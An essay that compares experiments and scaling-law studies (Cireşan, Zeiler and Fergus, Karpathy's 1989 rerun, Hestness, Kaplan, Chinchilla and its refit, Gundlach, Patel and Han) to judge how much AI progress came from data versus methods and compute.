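Of all the experiments on data, this one comes closest to something people could have done in 1926. One typist could have copied 10 million words in about two years, and clerks could have counted the neighbours of a few chosen words. But the result would have been useless, because any clerk could have picked the right word at a glance.

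Free labels are also unusual. Banko and Brill estimated that checking part-of-speech labels for a billion words would take people 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, unless better tools reduced the work.

### Old networks and more images

Schmidhuber's group set its 2010 record on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and 10,000 test images. More complicated methods had previously held the record. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) used only ordinary layers, without convolution or pre-training. Before every pass through the training data, the program slightly rotated, stretched, slanted and rippled each image, as an unsteady hand might, so the network rarely received the same image twice. The program rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike.

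| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 |

The best network got 35 test images wrong, compared with 39 for the previous record. A lead of four images could easily be luck, but the result shows that a simple, old method could at least match newer, more complicated ones. The network's second guess was right for 30 of the 35 images.

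Cireşan and colleagues thought progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Their graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have taken more than six months to train their best network. They estimated that processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so the same training would have taken about ten years.

Yet the experiment added data as well as computing power. The 60,000 labels provide only about a sixtieth of a bit for each of the 12 million weights, compared with a fifth of a bit for AlexNet. The team attributed the network's success on new digits to the almost endless supply of distorted images. The network learns from these images that a slightly tilted 3 is still a 3, even though they contain no new handwriting. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets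 on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported that combining several such networks lowered the error to 0.31% on MNIST, which is now mostly an exercise for beginners.

Photographs of objects are harder to classify, and a good network can perform very poorly on them when it has too little training data. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tested a network much like AlexNet on Caltech 101, the image collection that Fei-Fei Li made before ImageNet. They trained one copy only on Caltech images. For the other, they kept the first seven layers as trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images and trained only a new final layer on Caltech.

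| Caltech images per category | Correct, trained on Caltech only (%) | Correct, trained on ImageNet first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22.8 | 83.8 |
| 30 | 46.5 | 86.5 |

The best earlier method, which used hand-designed features, got 84.3% right with 30 training images per category. The same network design did slightly better than this method when it was trained on ImageNet first, and far worse when it wasn't. On the larger Caltech-256, the network trained on ImageNet used six images per category and still beat the best competing method, which used 60.

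The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of data. Zeiler and Fergus used a network built for more than a million images, and a smaller one would probably have done better with Caltech's few thousand. Training on ImageNet also took much more arithmetic, and ImageNet's pictures resemble Caltech's. On PASCAL, whose scenes are more crowded, the network trained on ImageNet was 3.2 points behind the best rival.

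Even so, the experiment helps explain why researchers ignored neural networks for so long. Anyone who compared the methods on Caltech 101 alone would have concluded, correctly for that amount of data, that hand-designed features were better. Zeiler and Fergus questioned whether tests with fewer than 10,000 training images were useful. Training a network on a huge general collection and then adapting it is now standard practice for both images and text.

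### The 1989 digit reader with modern help

Karpathy's 2022 rerun of LeCun's digit reader is especially useful because he changed the method and the data separately. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same 16 × 16 pixels and used the same number, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. LeCun's group had reported 102 errors on their test images. Karpathy's copy of the network made 82 on his, probably because the substitute digits and some details of the network differed. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days.

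He then added later techniques one after another, without changing the training images or making the network any slower to use.

| Technique added | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 method) | 23 | 82 |
| Outputs as probabilities, with a loss to match | 23 | 87 |
| Step sizes that adapt to each weight, and a pull towards smaller weights | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of each image by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
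| Dropout, and the curve max(0, x) | 80 | 32 |

Together, these changes removed 61% of the errors. With the new loss, the network got every training image right but did slightly worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting. The last two rows account for 40 of the 50 errors removed. Shifting the images and dropout both reduce overfitting, and Karpathy found that max(0, x) made little difference on its own in such a small network. Most of the improvement from the new methods therefore came from making up for a shortage of data. The extra passes would have raised the training time in 1989 from three days to almost twelve.

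Next he went back to the 1989 method and gave it 50,000 images, about seven times as many. Finally he combined the larger dataset with the modern techniques.

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Modern techniques | 32 errors | 24 errors |

The results are a real example of the problem of dividing credit. Moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right removes 58 errors. Adding the data first removes 28 of them (48%), but adding it after the techniques removes only 8 (14%). In either order, the techniques help more than the data, cutting the errors by more than half on both datasets. Counting the shifted images as extra data would divide the credit differently. Karpathy also chose the techniques while watching the test errors, which makes them look slightly better than they are, and a difference of eight errors could be partly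 luck.

Training on more data also took more computation. Karpathy made 100 passes through the 50,000 images, so the network processed about 30 times as many examples as in the original run. This would have taken about three months on LeCun's workstation.

Karpathy had nearly run out of easy improvements by then. A small transformer of about the same size did worse than the old convolutional design, and techniques such as residual connections matter mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that big further gains would need a larger model, more computing power to train it and more research on keeping the training stable. Training Cireşan's best network, for example, took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, which would have taken the 1989 workstation over 700 years. A larger model would also take longer to process each digit. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) is course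 material that invites students to repeat Karpathy's rerun and then try the modern techniques themselves.

### Regular but diminishing returns

Each of these experiments compares results for a few amounts of data. With results for more amounts, researchers can draw a curve and use it to predict the effect of adding more data.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, noticed that over five years models had grown larger and graphics chips more powerful, while the largest common image dataset had stayed at about a million images. They used an internal Google collection of 300 million images. A program had labelled the images using web pages and users' behaviour, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Training a 101-layer network on the collection took two months on 50 graphics chips.

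The network then learned other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene. Its scores rose by about the same amount each time the number of training images grew by a given factor, so going from 10 to 100 million images helped about as much as going from 30 to 300 million. The gains were modest. Training first on the 300 million images raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. Larger networks benefited more. On one object-finding test, the gain was about 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier study had found no further improvement at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks were too small.

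Later work supports this view of network size. The review *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) found that model size seemed to limit the benefit in every study of these huge collections. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used nearly 3 billion images, which gave a better model than 300 million did. The improvement appeared before the model had gone through even the smaller collection once, so running out of new images can't be the whole explanation. The larger collection may have contained better or more varied images.

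Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the most systematic early measurements, using about 50 years of graphics-chip time at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of a dataset and looked for the best model size for each portion. In four fields, the errors followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

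Here m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−b), whatever the starting amount, so a larger b means the error falls faster. Theory had suggested values of 0.5 or 1 for b, but the measured values were much smaller.

| Task | Exponent b | Reduction in error from twice the data | Data needed to halve the error |
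|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in images | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Transcribing speech | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times |

The last column follows from the exponents and assumes that the trend continues. It cannot continue forever, because some errors remain with any amount of data. Some labels are wrong, and the next word in a text is not always predictable. Hestness and colleagues had not reached that limit on the real tasks they tested.

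The power law also fails when the dataset is very small. With fewer than about 25 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the networks did hardly better than guessing. A researcher with a dataset that small would see no sign that the method would start working with more data. This is perhaps the best support in these experiments for the idea that good methods can go unnoticed until there is enough data.

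Model size also limits how much a system gains from more data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. For predicting words, the best model size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data, so ten times as much text needed about five times as many parameters.

### Scaling laws for language models

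*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) extended these measurements to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When nothing else limited performance, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text lowered it by about 6%. Increasing one while the other stayed fixed gave diminishing returns. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

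Their formula for a large model with limited text is

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

where D is the number of tokens. The loss here uses natural logarithms, so e raised to the loss is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to guess from. A hundred million words, about the most that a sponsor in 1926 could realistically have bought, is about 140 million of their tokens. The formula gives a loss of 3.4, like guessing among 30 tokens. With all 23 billion tokens the loss would be 2.1, like guessing among eight. These figures are for modern web text, and they assume a large transformer and the computing power to train it, neither of which the sponsor could have bought.

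Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any additional computing power should go into larger models. With ten times as much computing power, they would have made the model more than five times bigger and used less than twice as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found instead that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase.

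They traced the disagreement partly to how Kaplan's group had adjusted the step size during training. It shrank on the same schedule in every run, which suited long runs and made short ones look worse than they needed to be. Kaplan's group had also used mostly small models. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the text, for a similar amount of compute. (Some researchers count this better balance as an improvement in method.)

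### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never entirely predictable.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
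- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results, and α and β set how quickly the two extra losses shrink.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With 9 billion tokens, D^0.28 is about 613, so the data term is 410.7/613, or 0.67. Even if the model were infinitely large and its own term fell to zero, the loss could not go below 1.69 + 0.67 = 2.36. Only more text would lower it further. (The formula assumes that the model sees each token once, and repeating the text can help somewhat.)

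The same calculation for other sizes gives this table of losses:

| Parameters | 9 billion tokens | 90 billion tokens | 900 billion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.65 | 2.46 |
| 1 billion | 2.71 | 2.40 | 2.23 | 2.04 |
| 10 billion | 2.52 | 2.20 | 2.04 | 1.85 |
| 100 billion | 2.43 | 2.12 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| Unlimited | 2.36 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.69 |

Even with unlimited text, a model with 100 million parameters would not reach a loss below 2.46. A model with 1 billion parameters gets below that after training on 90 billion tokens of text.

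Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), so training the same model on more text takes more compute. Three of the models in the table need the same compute, 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The model with 10 billion parameters and 9 billion tokens has a loss of 2.52, the one with 100 million parameters and 900 billion tokens has a loss of 2.65, and the balanced one, with 1 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, has a loss of 2.40.

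Ten times as much compute would lower the loss of the larger of the two unbalanced models from 2.52 to 2.20 if spent on text, but only to 2.43 if spent on parameters. For the smaller model, which has 100 million parameters, it would lower the loss from 2.65 to 2.23 if spent on parameters, but only to 2.56 if spent on text. By the test for a bottleneck, the larger model most lacks text and the smaller one most lacks parameters. So data can be the bottleneck for one model but not for another that takes the same compute to train.

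The best balance is where raising N by 1% would lower the loss as much as raising D by 1%. If α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same for any budget. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work.

### How reliable the constants are

However, the published constants do not produce that rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) calculated that these constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla with 20. Besiroglu's group recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the published charts, and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed, and Hoffmann's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions.

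The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and it agrees with the rule of 20. With 9 billion tokens, it gives a lowest possible loss of 2.29, as do the original constants before rounding. A fit to a different collection of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gives 2.33. The limit in the worked example is therefore fairly secure. But the data term is 0.48 in the new fit instead of 0.67, so there is less to gain from adding text.

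*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on models trained with more compute than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

One likely weakness is that the formula adds the two terms, so in the table, going from 9 to 90 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.32 for small and large models alike. Sun's larger image networks gained more from extra data than the smaller ones did. Kaplan's formula lets the benefit of data depend on model size, and *Skaling* (2026) combines that feature with Chinchilla's separate exponents. On one large set of training runs, its errors were about a third as large as Chinchilla's when predicting bigger models and less than half as large when predicting longer training. For runs far beyond the fitted range, it was hardly better. If Kaplan's formula is right about how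 the benefit depends on model size, extra text helps a small model even less than the table suggests.

### Whether a better method changes the slope

A better method can lower the whole curve or make it steeper. Lowering the curve has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed number. Hestness and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting the weights in a network that predicts characters, and the better one lowered the loss by about 5%. With an exponent of 0.094, getting the same improvement from more data would take about 1.7 times as much text, whether the starting amount was a million characters or a billion.

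The advantage of a steeper curve grows with the amount of data. Suppose two methods perform equally on a small dataset, but one has an exponent of 0.10 and the other 0.12. When the dataset is a thousand times larger, the method with the lower exponent needs four times as much data as the other to match it. When the dataset is a million times larger, it needs 16 times as much.

Hestness and colleagues found only the less valuable kind of improvement, which lowers error without changing the exponent. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and so did two designs for speech. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found exponents similar to those of standard models in models that start with hidden or scrambled text and restore it over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. However, the best use of a given amount of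 compute called for 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text and a correspondingly smaller model. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) examines what determines the other constants if the exponents are fixed.

There are reasons to doubt that all methods improve at the same rate with more data. In Banko and Brill's experiment, the counting method went from among the best to the worst as the text grew, so the methods' curves must have had different slopes. The designs that Hestness's group compared were all strong neural networks, which may be why they behaved alike. Exponents are also hard to measure. The two fits to Chinchilla's training runs gave values of 0.285 and 0.366 for the exponent β, and a difference of that size between two methods would matter a great deal at large scale.

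A method that only lowers the curve can still greatly reduce the data needed to reach a given error rate. In Karpathy's rerun, seven times as many images reduced the errors of the 1989 method from 82 to 54, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22. If that trend continued, the 1989 method would need about 75 times as many images, or more than half a million, to match the 32 errors that modern techniques made with the original number. This estimate is very rough, because it rests on two measurements and such a small network would probably stop improving before reaching 32 errors. Few people in 1989 could have collected half a million labelled digits, but shifting the images by one pixel needed only a short program.

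Equal slopes would also mean that researchers can choose between methods on small datasets, since the better one stays ahead as the data grows. Hestness and colleagues recommend this, which weakens Gwern's argument that better methods had to wait for cheap computing. But they warn that the small dataset must be big enough for the power law to apply. LeCun's neural network worked well in 1989 with about 730 examples of each digit, but a network trained from scratch on Caltech 101, with about 30 training images for each kind of object, looked like a failure.

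## How recent gains divide between data and methods

Karpathy's network was small enough to train on a laptop, so he could try every combination of data and method and separate their effects. Training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, and developers seldom repeat a run just to test an older dataset. Researchers therefore often compare finished models that differ in data, method and compute all at once, and try to work out how much each factor contributed.

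### Measuring progress in compute

They usually express the answer as a compute-equivalent gain. To measure one, they train models of several sizes with the old method and the new one, and find how much compute each method needs to reach the same score. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Score on a test | Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
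| 40% | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| 50% | 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4 |
| 60% | 10²⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹⁹ | 8 |

The new method reaches with 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a score for which the old method needed 10¹⁹, a fourfold gain at that score. Each extra ten points takes ten times as much compute with the old method but only five times as much with the new one, so the gain doubles every ten points. Many estimates use a single gain for every scale, which would be wrong here.

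The same procedure works for a better dataset, but the choice of test then matters much more. Suppose researchers measure the loss on a fixed text that is 90% ordinary web chatter and 10% science. A developer replaces some of the chatter in the training data with textbooks, and the loss rises by 0.05 on chatter and falls by 0.40 on science. The average loss rises by 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.005, so the model is very slightly worse by this measure, although it may do far better in a science exam. Testing each model on text held back from its own training data doesn't solve this, because simple, repetitive sentences are easy to predict and a model trained on a dataset full of them would score very well.

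Benchmarks made of exam questions reflect the benefit of training on textbooks. They can also overstate it, because a developer can collect or write training text that resembles the questions, which raises the score more than the model's general ability.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of progress in methods comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models in 2024. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Ho's group concluded that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given result halving every eight months.

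The estimate assumes that methods improve steadily over time and are equally good in every laboratory at any moment. Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories differ. Those that can afford large training runs may also have better engineers and better data, which would make it impossible to determine statistically how much of a good result came from the size of the run. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. In an essay published by the research organization Epoch AI, a member of Ho's group writes that the true exponential growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate, and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". At that rate, the gain over the whole period would be about threefold.

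Comparing individual models gives even less stable estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would make training 5¹² (about 244 million) times more efficient in a year. The essay's best guess is that efficiency, counting all stages of training, improves around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

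Progress is easier to interpret when the dataset stays the same. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The later networks learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so better data cannot explain this gain. This annual rate is also much lower than the one Ho's group found for language.

### One large change and many small ones

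Gundlach's group looked for individual improvements that might account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as the function each neuron applies to its input, the way the network represents word order, or the rule for adjusting the weights. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two.

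The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures predicts that a small modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes, they measured only 7.9 times, as one would expect if some of the improvements partly fix the same problem.

The group then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The transformer's lead grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's curve was steeper, which is the more valuable kind of improvement and one that Hestness's group had not found between the designs it compared. The curve for a transformer without the improvements made after 2017 ran almost parallel to the modern one.

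The Chinchilla correction, which gives a model more text and fewer parameters for the same compute, also helps large models more than small ones. The advice from Kaplan's group and from Hoffmann's leads to similar models at small sizes, and very different ones later. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, and got these gains over an LSTM:

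| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. Ho's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than that total. The group suggests that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or an error in the curves could explain the difference.

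An error in the curves is a serious possibility, because nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold gain depends on extending a trend across five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope grow over that range. If a gain rises with the 0.20 power of compute, a 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10; if it rises with the 0.25 power, the same increase multiplies it by 18. When Gundlach's group varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. However, researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and have not made the same effort for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall less far behind.

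If the finding holds, much of the measured progress came from using one invention at ever larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew tenfold as compute increased, the standard measure would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over that period, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

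Gundlach and colleagues give a related example with mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of the network for each token. A series of ever larger ones becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement against an ordinary transformer, because each is twice as efficient as that baseline.

The experiments provide little evidence about data because the group trained all its models on the same kind of text, so it relies on other studies for that. Li and colleagues compared web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP and found most of the older ones within a factor of three of each other, but they reported a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

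### Millidge's argument for data

GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The Epoch AI essay describes this as hard to believe, because the two designs are not so different.

Forecasters usually split AI progress into compute and algorithms, and attribute to algorithms any gains that don't come from more compute. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks a large fraction of those gains comes from better data, and would count data separately. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, although their design and training setup are nearly the same. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the datasets. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's data included large amounts of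 mathematics, code and questions chosen or written to teach the skills that benchmarks test.

Developers also pay heavily for such data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, and according to Millidge most of this came from labelling data for the big laboratories. They pay doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, and programmers to build copies of websites for models to practise on.

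Millidge bases this on experience in the field and gives no detailed measurements, and the examples have weaknesses. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, so extra compute may explain part of the difference. The spending on data shows that developers expect a return, but not how large that return is. Millidge also suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, measuring progress by loss on a fixed collection of old forum posts would make the newer model look worse.

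Byrnes tried a rough division for one case. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy's nanochat, a small model that anyone can train, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the factors might be:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning methods
- 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently
- 8 from better data

On these figures, data accounts for 45% of the logarithmic gain not due to hardware. Byrnes chose the factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so they are an informed guess, but they show that a large role for data is compatible with modest progress in methods. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

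The Epoch AI essay accepts that data explains much of the gain but doubts that it explains all of it, because studies that try to exclude models trained on the output of larger ones still find very fast progress. It also notes that models kept improving over the previous year even though training compute grew little. Better data explains that more easily than methods that help only with more compute.

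Millidge proposed a direct test of whether newer data or newer methods help more. It would take a model design and training recipe from 2022 and another from 2025, and train each separately on 2022 data and 2025 data with the same compute.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a larger version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the later ones used newer methods for adjusting weights, tracking word order and keeping signals at a steady size. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger selection from the whole web. UltraFineWeb was built using a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

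Patel and Han trained models from scratch using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newest recipe gave 3.7.

They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in the scores. Patel and Han concluded that improvements in recipes and datasets are mostly independent.

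Their figure for the newest recipe and dataset together does not fit this conclusion well. If scores rise by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the recipe or data, independent improvements should multiply. The joint gain would then be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. Even the top of their error range, 1.65-fold a year, compounds to only about 20.

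So the credit again depends on the order. If Patel and Han measured each separate gain with the other ingredient left at its 2019 version, the figures work out as follows:

- Data first: new data gives 12.0, and the new recipe then adds a factor of only 1.25. Data gets 92% of the gain in logarithms.
- Recipe first: the new recipe gives 3.7, and new data then adds a factor of about 4. Data gets 52%.

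Data contributes more than methods in both orders, but the margin differs greatly. A formula can account for 88% of the variation among 49 combinations and still be far off for the combination of the newest data and recipe. The compute budgets may matter too. For a gain of 44, the newest pair would have to match the 2019 pair's score with about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, enough to train a model of about 40 million parameters. Such a small model may not be able to use everything that the new data and recipe offer. The same thing happened in Gundlach's experiments, where the calculated gain was 21.7 but the measured gain was 7.9.

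The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gundlach's largest gain came from the transformer, which every recipe in Patel and Han's comparison already used. Patel and Han also looked for the best balance of parameters and text in every combination, so no recipe could gain from the Chinchilla correction. Their comparison therefore covered only the kind of small change for which Gundlach's group found a gain of less than tenfold, and their figure of 3.7 is consistent with that.

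Patel and Han warn that their results might not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully selected text. A large model can learn from almost anything useful, and strict filtering could leave it with so little text that it has to repeat it dozens of times. The experiment measured mainly data quality, because 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough for only about 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset. On the other hand, with more than about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model trained on OpenWebText would have to repeat text, and the newer dataset's size would also become an advantage.

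The choice of benchmark also affected the result. The Pile, which combines 22 sources, including patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Most of the test questions are in ordinary web English, and patents do little to prepare a model for them. A programming test would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

The comparison could not capture some of the most important work on methods. Large training runs fail in ways that small ones don't. The training signal explodes, the chips run out of memory, or thousands of machines wait for one another. A method that prevents such a failure has little or no compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but developers cannot train the largest models without it. Preventing these failures let developers use far more compute and text, and Patel and Han think this may have been the main contribution of research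 on model design.

The 12-fold gain comes only partly from new data in the ordinary sense. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The older pages were already available, but researchers got better at choosing among them. The filters they use are programs that someone had to invent, so one could call this progress in methods. The gain gives little support to the idea that good methods already existed and only lacked new text.

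### A design that depended on its data

A method's value can depend on the training data, as it does for the *Canon layer*, a recent addition to the transformer. An ordinary transformer moves information between tokens only through attention. A Canon layer also takes a weighted mixture of the internal numbers for each token and the three before it, and adds the mixture to that token's numbers. The network learns the weights, which add less than 0.2% to its parameter count.

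In tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, any benefit from Canon layers was generally smaller than the differences caused by random starting weights. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) then compared transformers with and without these layers on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The layers helped in all eight matched pairs. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the other model's final score on a broad knowledge test, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4.

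These runs used at least ten times as much text as the earlier tests, and the text was better. It came from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, which contains filtered web pages and versions rewritten by a language model. Allen-Zhu cannot say whether the extra tokens or the better data revealed the benefit. Either way, someone who had tested Canon layers only on the earlier data would have dropped a useful design.

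Nvidia reported that models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, scored 3 points higher with the Nemotron-CC dataset than with one well-known dataset and 7 points higher than with another, on average over ten benchmarks. Canon layers raised the average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 points in models of the same size, so the datasets mattered more than this change of design. But Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer, after careful tuning of the step size, beat Nvidia's by 2.5 points on the same data with the same training budget. Tuning is part of the method, and if one recipe in a comparison is poorly tuned, a gain that came from tuning could easily be attributed to data.

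### Where compute explains most of the gain

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) seems to leave little role for either data or methods in recent gains. The paper uses the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. It estimates how much of each score came from compute, the release date and the developer, and treats the rest as specific to the model.

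For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared by the whole field made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Differences in efficiency between developers were larger, up to 61-fold, but they mainly improved small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

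Data contributes to all of these figures. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and tokens with the usual formula, so the 80 to 90% includes the effect of having more text. They count better text towards the developer's advantage, since their definition of a company's "secret sauce" includes high-quality datasets as well as engineering and fine-tuning. Once the whole field adopts a better dataset, its effect becomes part of the 7.5-fold gain.

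Microsoft had the largest advantage of any major developer, at 60.5-fold. It makes the Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text and which Millidge cites as evidence for the power of data. Part of that advantage probably comes from how compute is counted. When a larger model writes the training text, the usual compute figure for the small model leaves out the compute that the larger one needed. Epoch AI's essay notes that DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because the larger model had already been trained.

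### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

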